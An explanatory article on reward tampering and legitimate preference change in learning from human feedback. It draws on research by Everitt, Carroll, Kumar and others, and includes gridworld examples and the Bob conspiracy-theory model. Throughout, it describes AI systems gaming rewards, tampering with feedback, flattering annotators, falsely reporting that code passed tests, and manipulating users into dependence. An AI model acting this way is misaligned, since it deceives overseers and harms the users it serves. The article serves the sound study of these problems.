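# Reward tampering and legitimate preference change in learning from human feedback

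## How a system learns a reward from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare or rate samples of that behaviour, developers fit a statistical model to those judgments, and training adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well on the model. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

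Because the scores come from people, a system can get a better score either by doing what people like or by changing what they like. Sometimes that change is manipulation, and sometimes it is the system's purpose, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Researchers studying reward tampering and legitimate preference change try to tell these cases apart. They also ask which judgment should count when a person judges the same behaviour differently before and after the system has influenced them.

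### States, actions and rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) introduces the vocabulary using a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current situation, here the room's temperature. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, such as switching the heater on or off. The *reward function* is a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is. The thermostat's reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each state, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". A policy may also give the probability of each action, so a language model that can answer the same question in several ways is also a policy.

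Suppose the room starts at 65 degrees, warms by two degrees each step the heater is on, and cools by two degrees each step the heater is off. Under the policy just given, the temperature over five steps is 67, 69, 71, 69, 71. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the *cumulative reward* is 4. A policy that never turns the heater on has a cumulative reward of 0.

The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the training optimises for. With a horizon of one step, switching the heater on at 65 has no advantage, because the room reaches 67 with heating and 63 without, and both earn 0. With a horizon of two, heating twice brings the room to 69 and earns 1, which no other pair of actions does. A longer horizon can thus make a first step worthwhile even if it earns nothing by itself, and the same applies when that step changes somebody's mind.

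In symbols, training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected cumulative reward over a horizon $H$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows. For a chatbot the state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the policy is the language model. In the standard form of RLHF, Lambert explains, the horizon is a single step. Training draws a prompt from a fixed dataset, the model produces one reply, the reply gets one score, and the next prompt has nothing to do with the last. Developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as one longer episode, and then the horizon grows with it.

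### Fitting the reward model

Nobody can write out the reward function for a good answer. *Reward modelling* instead learns a reward function, called a *reward model*, from people's judgments and then trains a policy to score highly on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argues that having a person score every action would be far too expensive, since a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Contractors instead compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds per pair. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour was enough for it to learn the tasks, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

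People can also rate a single reply, say from 1 to 5. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some tasks, and according to Lambert, comparisons remain the usual training data. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated reply to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each reply a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

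$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal scores lower it to 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice, the reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picked A and 1.31 when the person picked B. The model is built so that, once fitted, it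 can score replies no person has seen.

The formula assumes that a person's preferences fit on a single scale, so anyone who ranks A over B and B over C must lean towards A over C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason for looking at other models. The formula also assumes that preferences are fixed. One function $r$ has to explain every comparison in the dataset, and there is no term for the date or for anything that has happened to the person between comparisons. Lambert doubts that preferences stay fixed even in paid labelling, where judging many examples in a row may shift what the labeller prefers.

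Finally, the person's mistakes in the model are random, and they become rare as the gap in reward between the two options widens. Christiano and colleagues thought people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of either answer from going above 95%.

Systematic bias in people's choices is a bigger problem than random error, because more data averages out random error but not bias. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, place formulas that infer reward from choices in a family called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value to the chooser. They object that people depart from this model in systematic ways: they are swayed by how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than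 gains, and anchor their estimates on the first number they hear. If annotators picked the more flattering of two equally accurate replies 73 times in 100, the fitted model would score the flattering reply a full point higher, and ten times as much data would only make that estimate more precise.

### Training the policy on it

In the second phase, the policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. They need a limit of this kind because the reward model is an estimate from a limited sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model a local approximation because the data don't fully determine the scores of replies outside the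 range that people compared. A policy strongly optimized for high scores can end up producing such replies.

In practice, these phases can overlap or repeat. Christiano and colleagues ran them at the same time, sending contractors new clips and training the reward model on their comparisons while the policy was still learning. Companies that train language models work in rounds. Meta, for example, collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons of replies from the current model or a close relative, because models write differently and judgments about one model's replies transfer poorly to another's. The people who give feedback in a later round therefore judge behaviour that earlier feedback produced.

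RLHF is now one stage of training among several. By Lambert's account, developers first use worked examples to teach a model to follow instructions, then combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Some 2026 recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, train specialist models for separate domains and then merge their skills into one model, though practice varies widely between laboratories. AI models also supply some of the judgments that people once gave, but the developers of the leading models do not publish the proportion. A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about the person making the comparisons.

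### Who judges, and how much at once

The contractors of 2017 watched a robot that did not interact with them. Much of the feedback for language models also comes from outside annotators, who judge replies on behalf of users. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, following long written instructions about what to favour. Their scores reflect a reply's effects on the user over the following weeks only if the annotators foresee those effects.

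In the interface that Anthropic built for its early RLHF work, however, the same paid worker talked with the model and chose between its replies. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answer. The worry is *sycophancy*, a model's habit of flattering people or agreeing with what they already believe.

Users also give feedback, with a thumbs-up or by choosing between two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta used such signals from its chatbot, where users could press and hold on a reply to mark it with a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained one reward model to predict that reaction from the reply and up to ten turns of preceding conversation. They trained a second on comparisons by expert annotators and a third to detect harmful replies, then optimised the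 policy against all three. Each Love reaction came from the same user the chatbot was replying to.

A score that predicts users' reactions is sensitive to how the conversation has gone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots already in public use, trained models to make such predictions. In a small study their predictions closely tracked those of the project's ordinary preference reward model, but the team judged them unfit for direct optimisation. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models learned to reward flattery. Users also reacted to concrete answers rather than to the clarifying questions that came before them, so the models learned to favour long answers over questions. The predicted approval of a reply also depended too much on how content the user had seemed a turn earlier. The team used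 these models only to provide an extra score for ranking sampled replies.

The clarifying question shows why it matters how much of a conversation a person rates at once. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter of resignation, and the chatbot first asks whether she has another job lined up. If she rates that question immediately, she might give it a 2. If she rates the whole conversation half an hour later, after the question has saved her from a mistake, she might give it a 5, which also rewards the question. A score for the whole conversation lets training reward steps whose benefits come later, as the longer horizon did for the thermostat. But by the time she gives that score, everything the chatbot has said may have influenced her judgment. If it had spent the half hour soothing her until she was content with a bad letter, she might have given that conversation a 5 too.

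### What the scores contain

A rating of 5 reflects more than what a person wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the term *cognitive state*, written θ, for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs, moods and passing appetites. They write the person's reward function as $R_\theta$ because it depends on this state. They give a practical working definition of the reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning technique would produce if it were used at that moment to learn how the person evaluates each possible step.

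Learned rewards contain much that few people would call a preference. A system that treats clicks as preferences will learn that people prefer clickbait. One that assumes people choose nearly optimally may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Someone who swears off doughnuts and then eats one will appear to want doughnuts.

Beliefs enter $R_\theta$ in the same way. A man who thinks a herbal remedy is harmless will approve of a chatbot that recommends it. Once he learns that it interferes with his heart medicine, he will rate the same reply lower. His $R_\theta$ has changed, although he wanted to stay healthy all along. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is odd to call this a change of reward, and would rather model beliefs separately where possible. They count it as one because current techniques do not separate beliefs from the other components of the reward.

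One proposal for separating people's preferences from their biases is to list the known biases and correct for them, but the list may miss some, and then the correction goes wrong without anyone noticing. Another is to learn a person's biases and preferences together from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that limits this second approach. Behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person who pursues their goals imperfectly from one who is skilfully working against them, even if we favour simpler explanations. A losing chess player may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Anyone would assume the first, but they would be relying on knowledge about people that the moves do not contain. For the foreseeable future, then, a reward model will learn from people as they were when they answered.

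People's preferences change, but existing alignment techniques model them with a single, static reward function, as Carroll and colleagues observe. Lambert traces this habit to the fields from which reinforcement learning came, where engineers could take the reward as given. That works for a thermostat, because the heater changes the temperature of the room but leaves the target at 70. A chatbot's replies, however, affect the beliefs and moods that its scores depend on, and a policy may score higher by influencing those than by giving better answers. Researchers call this feedback tampering when the influence is inappropriate. Neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the training that follows distinguishes scores raised by influencing the person from scores raised by better answers. In both, a higher score counts as evidence of better behaviour, on the assumption that the way a person evaluates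 replies stays the same while the system acts on that person.

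## What counts as tampering when the user can change

We can't tell from a score alone whether a system earned it by good work or by tampering, so we need something to compare the score with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) provides this by separating three things that the word "reward" usually covers. The *intended reward* expresses the task the designer or user wants done. The *implemented reward* is the function that is running, typically a computer program such as a reward model. The *observed reward* is the number this program sends to the system at each step.

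In symbols, let $w_t$ stand for the settings of the implemented reward function at step $t$ and $w_*$ for the settings the designer intended. In state $s_t$ the system observes

$$R(s_t; w_t), \quad \text{while the intended reward is} \quad R(s_t; w_*).$$

The implemented settings, unlike the intended ones, have a time index because they can change when a user corrects them or the system interferes with them.

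Designers expect the two functions to match eventually if certain conditions hold, whether or not they state those conditions. Everitt and colleagues call these the *intended-RF conditions*, where RF stands for reward function. Usually, the conditions are that the system leaves alone both the program that computes its reward and the feedback that trains it. A system tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. A chatbot that answers a question and gets a rating also influences its reward model, but this isn't tampering because the designers planned for it. A system can tamper without understanding what it is doing, as long as an action can change the reward function and the change increases its reward.

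### Rocks and diamonds

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a *gridworld*, a toy environment laid out like a board game. An agent, here a simulated robot, moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its intended task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. Two settings fix what each object there is worth:

$$R_t = w_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + w_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

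Each setting is either +1 or −1, and at the start both are reversed, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. When the robot steps on the user's square, both settings change to their intended values, which represents a person correcting the system. Each setting also has its own reward-parameter square, which flips the setting when the robot steps on it. The intended-RF conditions are that the robot doesn't detour around the user and doesn't step on the parameter squares.

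In the simplest case, one diamond and one rock are within reach. The table gives the reward per step once the objects are in place.

| What the robot does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, brings the rock | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond setting, brings both | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

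An agent trained to maximise observed reward will end up with the behaviour in the bottom row, or another way to reach the same settings. The robot that only brings the rock never touches a parameter square, but its behaviour still counts as tampering because the designer was relying on the user to correct the settings and the robot prevented that.

The rules of movement alone don't show that any of this is tampering. Someone who knew only those rules could take the parameter squares for ordinary switches and the user for an obstacle. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and their definition applies only after someone has specified which part of the environment is the reward function and what the designer was relying on.

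### Tampering and gaming

An agent can change its reward function directly, as the robot does on the parameter squares. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Feedback tampering changes the function indirectly, through the feedback that trains it. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes and installs its own update instead. They class feedback tampering as a kind of reward-function tampering because, in both, the implemented function ends up different from what it should have been.

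An agent tampers with the reward function's *inputs* when it falsifies the information that reaches the function but leaves the function itself unchanged. In a second version of the gridworld, the robot's camera covers only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds the camera shows in the goal area. The robot can add fake diamonds to the picture. After adding four, it walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without having moved any real diamonds. Turning the camera also changes what the reward function receives, but designers expect that. A change counts as tampering when it alters the relation between scene and picture by more than the designers intended to allow.

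An agent can game a badly written reward function without interfering with the reward process, by doing something the function rewards too highly. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish gaming from tampering using two assumptions that designers normally make about feedback. Feedback is *secure* if it arrives as its source gave it and *accurate* if it represents what the designer truly prefers. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback. They imagine an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded based on unemployment, inflation and other indicators. If it sacrifices something important that the indicators leave out, it is gaming the reward. If it alters the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while just as many people are out of work, it is tampering. The distinction is less clear for input tampering. Everitt and colleagues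 exclude gaming from reward tampering in general, yet they also call input tampering a special variety of gaming, since the function is intact and only its inputs are false.

A chatbot that writes code for a user who rates the result could raise its reward in three ways. It could pad its answers because the reward model overvalues length, which is gaming. It could report that the program passed its tests when it never ran them, which corrupts the information the user bases her judgment on. Or it could convince her that testing is a waste of time. In the first two cases, the rating can be checked against her own dislike of padding or the missing test log. In the third, she may see that the program is untested and still keep her high rating.

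### When the agent changes the user

Kumar and colleagues centre their paper on this problem. They built REALab, a simulation platform for testing whether agents tamper, at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their main example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's reports of satisfaction. The assistant could raise its ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy. It could also raise them by persuading the user that the services easiest to automate matter most, or that sources likely to criticise the assistant shouldn't be trusted. The user might have objected to all of this beforehand and still rate the assistant highly afterwards.

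In the simulation, a pair of blocks stands in for the user, and the distance between them represents the reward. The agent can push the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the reward reading briefly, while moving the other also shifts every later reading, so the blocks can represent both a distorted rating and a lasting change in what the user prefers. In a task where the agent was supposed to gather apples, a standard reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks to carry them around, because moving the blocks changed the reading by far more than the apples were worth. The corruption is easy to measure because the simulator has access to both the number the feedback source wrote and the number the agent read.

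Nobody has such a record for a person. Kumar and colleagues formally define the assistant's true reward as the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", and corruption as the difference between those preferences and the ones the user reports. Using this definition to find out whether the games were manipulation is circular, because we would need to know that already to identify the true reward. Elsewhere they describe the goal as an assistant that conforms to the user's *current* preferences, which is a different standard once the user is hooked. They admit that tampering is tricky to define precisely, even though people have clear intuitions about particular cases.

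The gridworld avoids the difficulty because Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed intended task, so nothing the robot does can change $w_*$. After the robot has flipped the settings, we can still compare the observed 2 with the intended 0. Now suppose the assistant's user would originally have rated an evening of Spanish practice 4 and an evening of games 2. Two months later she rates the practice 1 and the games 5, and the assistant receives a 5 every evening. Each of those scores is 3 points too high by her original reward, but there is no gap by her altered reward. To call this tampering, we must first judge that the change was illegitimate, meaning that her new preferences don't deserve the authority the old ones had and 2 is still the right score for an evening of games.

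A reasonable reply is that the definition in Everitt and colleagues refers to conditions and doesn't require comparing two rewards after the event. A designer could include "do not make users dependent on anything" in the conditions, and the assistant would then be tampering whatever its user came to think of the games. This is useful in practice, but the designer still has to judge in advance which changes leave a person's judgment fit to follow, because a condition belongs on the list only if people's feedback can be expected to match the intended reward while it holds. Forbidding dependence while permitting persuasion by good evidence already makes that judgment. The designer can't avoid it, since ruling out every influence on how users evaluate things would make all teaching tampering, and leaving users out of the conditions would allow the games.

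Users can also want to drop conditions they set themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order her fast food. Even if she simply changed her mind, it is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. In a second version, training the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction led it to soothe her worries about her health, because this worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what it did, although she would have been horrified at the start. The assistant broke her condition, but Alice set that condition herself and now waives it.

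Part of the difficulty disappears when the change depends on a false belief. If the assistant had told its user that the games would improve her memory, anyone could check the claim. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring behaviour as the person would evaluate it with correct beliefs, though they note that choosing this standard is itself a normative decision. This standard doesn't help with a user who knows how the games affect her evenings and likes them anyway.

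Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that changing the user shouldn't count as reward tampering. In the systems they study, which recommend news and social media posts, the reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers. Recommendations don't alter this rule, but they can alter the user, who is part of the system's environment and whose interests affect which state comes next. They therefore call this *user tampering* and class it as tampering with transitions. Their reasoning supports the point about $w_*$, because the user's interests play much the same role as the intended reward but change with the system's actions. Their label seems right for recommenders. In RLHF, the user's judgments train the reward function, so feedback tampering is the better name, even though the change in the user could be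 the same.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a test that needs no intended reward. A system is exploiting its influence if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The test can be precise because it is about cause and effect, but for the same reason it can't separate good influence from bad. A tutor who assigns dull exercises in September so that a student will enjoy mathematics by June would count as exploiting influence, because the tutor would teach differently if students' tastes never changed.

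### A tutor, a flatterer and a therapist

Suppose this student gives an AI tutor a 2 in September whenever it asks her to prove a formula instead of giving her the answer, but by June she gives the same behaviour a 5. Like the assistant's ratings, the tutor's rose because it changed the person giving them. The definition counts this as legitimate only if the designers were relying on that change, so that her feedback was supposed to match the intended reward after she had learned something. That is a fair assumption for educational assistants, since Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main thing such a system has to offer. Her ability to prove formulas also provides a check that doesn't depend on her ratings, because a tutor that convinced her memorising them was enough might also get a 5 in June, but she would still be unable to prove anything.

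Flattery is harder to classify than it looks, because it can raise a score in two ways. A model that exploits a taste for flattery its annotators already had is gaming the reward, because nothing about them has changed. But if a compliment puts the user in a good mood and she then rates a weak answer higher than she otherwise would have, that is feedback tampering, because the model influenced her while she was judging it. Both can produce the same conversation and the same rating, and only the rating she would have given without the compliment would show the difference. Carroll and colleagues describe sycophancy in terms closer to tampering. They think RLHF may lead a model to win over annotators by any available means, including flattery, an air of authority and hiding information. We can be fairly confident in condemning this kind of flattery, since most people who found out that a compliment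 had raised their rating would want to take the rating back.

Leaving the reward process untouched can be the wrong thing for a therapy chatbot to do. Carroll and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose developers fit a personal reward model to a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the developers then train the chatbot to score well on that fixed model, it will probably encourage those ways of thinking without tampering with anything, even if Charlie would have come to question them later. A chatbot that helped him question them would change how he evaluates it, and it would score worse by his early standards.

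People go to therapy to change, so a designer can reasonably include some change in the conditions, as with the tutor. But a request for change doesn't settle its direction. Suppose Charlie wanted to feel less anxious at work, and after six months of talking to the chatbot he resigns and is glad he did. At the start he would have rated that outcome a 1, and now he rates it a 5. The chatbot may have helped him notice what he cared about. Or it may have steered him towards resigning because users who resign give higher ratings. The ratings are the same in both cases, and we can't use an exam to tell them apart, as we could for the student.

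## Which reward to optimise, and how the best policies diverge

Suppose that, besides his ratings, Charlie's developers knew how he would score every possible step in every frame of mind he could come to have, and how anything the chatbot might say would change his frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues grant developers this knowledge to see how much of the problem would remain. Most of it does, because the developers still have to choose which of Charlie's scores to add up, and the best behaviour depends on that choice.

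### A decision process in which the reward can change

The thermostat is an example of a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, in which there is a single reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) by adding a person whose evaluations can change:

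$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ the set of actions, and $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states the person could reach under some policy. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state, so a single action can change both the world and the person. As before, $R_\theta$ is the person's reward function in cognitive state $\theta$.

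Every $R_\theta$ scores every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober woman can have firm views about what her friends should do when she is drunk, and may disagree with those views once she is drunk. A DR-MDP can represent both her sober and her drunk evaluations.

Carroll and colleagues argue that we still have to choose which reward to optimise, even if we treat the cognitive state as part of the world and write a single reward function that takes it into account. The choice is only harder to see. A single function needs one number for each step. The obvious candidate is the score the person gives at that moment, but that is only one option, and it leaves out what she thought of the step beforehand. Once somebody has chosen how to combine the scores, an ordinary Markov decision process can always represent the result by including the whole history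 in the state and giving the total reward at the last step. Since this works for any way of combining the scores, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

We can still say what is best from one point of view. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total to expect from a policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step:

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_\theta(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \mid \pi\right]$$

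A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if no other policy has a higher $V_\theta$. Here θ has no time index because every score is based on the same cognitive state, even if the person passes through many while the policy runs. If some policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state in $\Theta$, it is a natural choice for the best policy overall. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*.

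### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate normative ambiguity with Bob, whose AI system has two options at each step. It can influence him by showing him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. Or it can do nothing, in which case he is in his natural state by the next step. These are his two reward functions:

| | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
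|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even when he has come to believe them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he has stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that Bob could plausibly report if asked in each state. For example, a man who despises conspiracy theorists may object most strongly to a system that would show him the theories after he had become one.

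Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for ten steps. The totals for two simple policies depend on which Bob gives the scores:

| Who scores the steps | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Only the 800 total combines scores from natural Bob and influenced Bob. If the system always influences him, natural Bob scores the first step at −100, and influenced Bob scores the other nine at 100 each. In the last row, the Bob who exists at the end scores all ten steps. This is natural Bob under "never influence" and influenced Bob under "always influence", where he also scores the step that converted him.

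Natural Bob can't get more than 10 from any step, and influenced Bob can't get more than 100. Each policy is therefore the best possible for one of them and the worst for the other, which makes the case normatively ambiguous. The ambiguity depends on the reward values as well as on Bob changing. If influenced Bob gave everything a reward of −100, he would be indifferent between all policies, and "never influence" would be best for both Bobs.

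Most readers will probably side with natural Bob when the example is about conspiracy theories. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user to exercise.

When each moment's own Bob gives the scores, the result also depends on how long the system runs. Over $H$ steps, never influencing him earns $10H$. Influencing him throughout earns −100 once and 100 on each of the remaining $H-1$ steps, a total of $100H - 200$. Influence pays when

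$$100H - 200 > 10H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad H > \tfrac{20}{9} \approx 2.2.$$

Inaction scores higher than influence with a horizon of one step (10 against −100) or two steps (20 against 0), but influence scores higher with three (100 against 30). These scores contradict an appendix to the paper, which lists Bob's case among those where influence is optimal at every horizon. The system also gains nothing by waiting, since each step of delay replaces a score of 100 with 10.

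Bob's case is typical of a larger class. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a permanent change of mind. If the person's long-run average score per step can be higher after the change than the best average available without it, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that is optimal by the scores the person would give at each step will change the person. The loss from changing someone happens once, but the gain recurs at every later step, so even a small gain eventually outweighs a large loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning explains why influencing him gives a higher total score from the third step.

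### Four ways to add up the scores

The last two rows of Bob's table correspond to objectives that a developer could train for. So do the first two, if the developer decides in advance which Bob has authority. In all of them, the system maximises the expected sum of the scores over the horizon. They differ in which cognitive state the scores come from:

| Objective | Sum to maximise | Who scores step $t$ |
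|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The person as they are at that step |
| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The person as they are at the end |
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The person as they were at the start |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The person in a cognitive state, θ*, that somebody has judged to be the right one |

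Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in total. Of the other four, one counts only the next step and three refer to how things would have gone without the system.

An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with the *inaction policy* of always doing nothing. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for ten steps, both real-time and final reward create an influence incentive. Initial reward doesn't, because the inaction policy is the best one by natural Bob's scores.

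Developers rarely choose between these objectives explicitly. They maximise a sum of rewards that does not include θ, and which objective the sum resembles depends on who gave the feedback and when.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning over many steps are the clearest case of real-time reward. The reward for each recommendation is usually a click or some other sign of engagement. Each click depends on the user's frame of mind at the time, which earlier recommendations have influenced, so a month's total combines scores she gave in different frames of mind. A chatbot would have the same objective if its users rated every reply and developers trained it to maximise the total over a whole conversation. Carroll and colleagues described this in 2024 as something developers could do, but did not know it to be common practice.

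A rating of the whole conversation at the end is closer to final reward. This has the advantage that people often understand something better afterwards, like the user who came to appreciate the clarifying question about her resignation letter. But a user whom the chatbot has soothed into accepting a bad letter also gives her rating afterwards. Final reward gives no weight to what people thought before the system influenced them, unless they still think it. In Bob's case, influence yields more reward than inaction even with a horizon of one step, because Bob scores the step after the system has converted him. He gives it 100, whereas natural Bob would have given inaction 10.

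Ordinary RLHF resembles optimising final reward if we count each *token* (the word or word fragment a language model produces at a time) as a step. An annotator reads two replies and judges each in the frame of mind that reading it produced, so flattery or an authoritative tone early in a reply can affect how the annotator judges the rest. The comparison assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before each new reply, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of a preference change. If we instead count the whole reply as one step, the same training resembles optimising only the next step's reward. Whether RLHF "optimises final reward" therefore depends on what we count as a step.

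Optimising initial reward corresponds to learning a reward model once and then optimising a policy against it over many steps, as Charlie's developers did. This holds only if giving the feedback doesn't itself change the person.

Some methods infer the reward without asking for ratings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of a room is evidence of what they want, including things they would never think to mention. Carroll and colleagues class this as similar to initial reward, except that a room may reflect preferences from several different times. For example, a guitar in the corner may show what its owner wanted ten years ago.

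Privileged reward covers any method that treats one cognitive state as authoritative throughout. Attempts at this include correcting a person's choices for known biases and philosophical proposals to ask what people would want if they were calm and fully informed. The authoritative state may be one that nobody ever reaches. The objective is unobjectionable if the developers choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one to choose.

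These correspondences are rougher than the formulas suggest. To derive them, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can infer from what it observes which cognitive state the person giving feedback is in, that people in the same cognitive state react in the same way, and that training covers the range of people the system will meet in use. The first assumption is fairly reasonable for a recommender with years of a user's history, but much less so for outside annotators, who don't appear in the conversations they judge. If annotators supply the scores, the system's direct incentive is to influence the annotators. The effect on users then depends on whether the same techniques work on them.

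If the assumptions fail, the reward model blends the scores of different people in different frames of mind. Carroll and colleagues argue that this amounts to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose. Training on it can still create influence incentives, and it would weigh everyone's earlier and later preferences correctly only by luck. They therefore regard the correspondences as a favourable interpretation of current practice.

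### When the first reward keeps its authority

Initial reward looks like the safe choice because the scores come from the person as they were before the system acted, so the system can't raise them by changing what the person thinks. In Bob's case this works as long as he starts in his natural state.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward, the best policy is to influence him at every step, which earns 1,000 over ten steps by influenced Bob's scores. In the model, he would return to his natural state after a single step without the theories, so the system has to keep showing them to him to keep him a conspiracy theorist. If he recovers anyway, through some small chance the system doesn't control, he will object to the theories, but the system will still show them to him and convert him back because the old scores still apply. Carroll and colleagues call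 this *reward lock-in*. They adapted the term from *value lock-in*, the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society, and apply it to one person whom a system unnaturally keeps in a particular way of evaluating things.

Relearning the reward from time to time helps only if Bob happens to recover just before the developers ask him what he wants. The system will then learn from the new reward model to leave him alone. If they ask him while he is influenced, he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the system will go on supplying them, so he will probably still be influenced at the next round of retraining.

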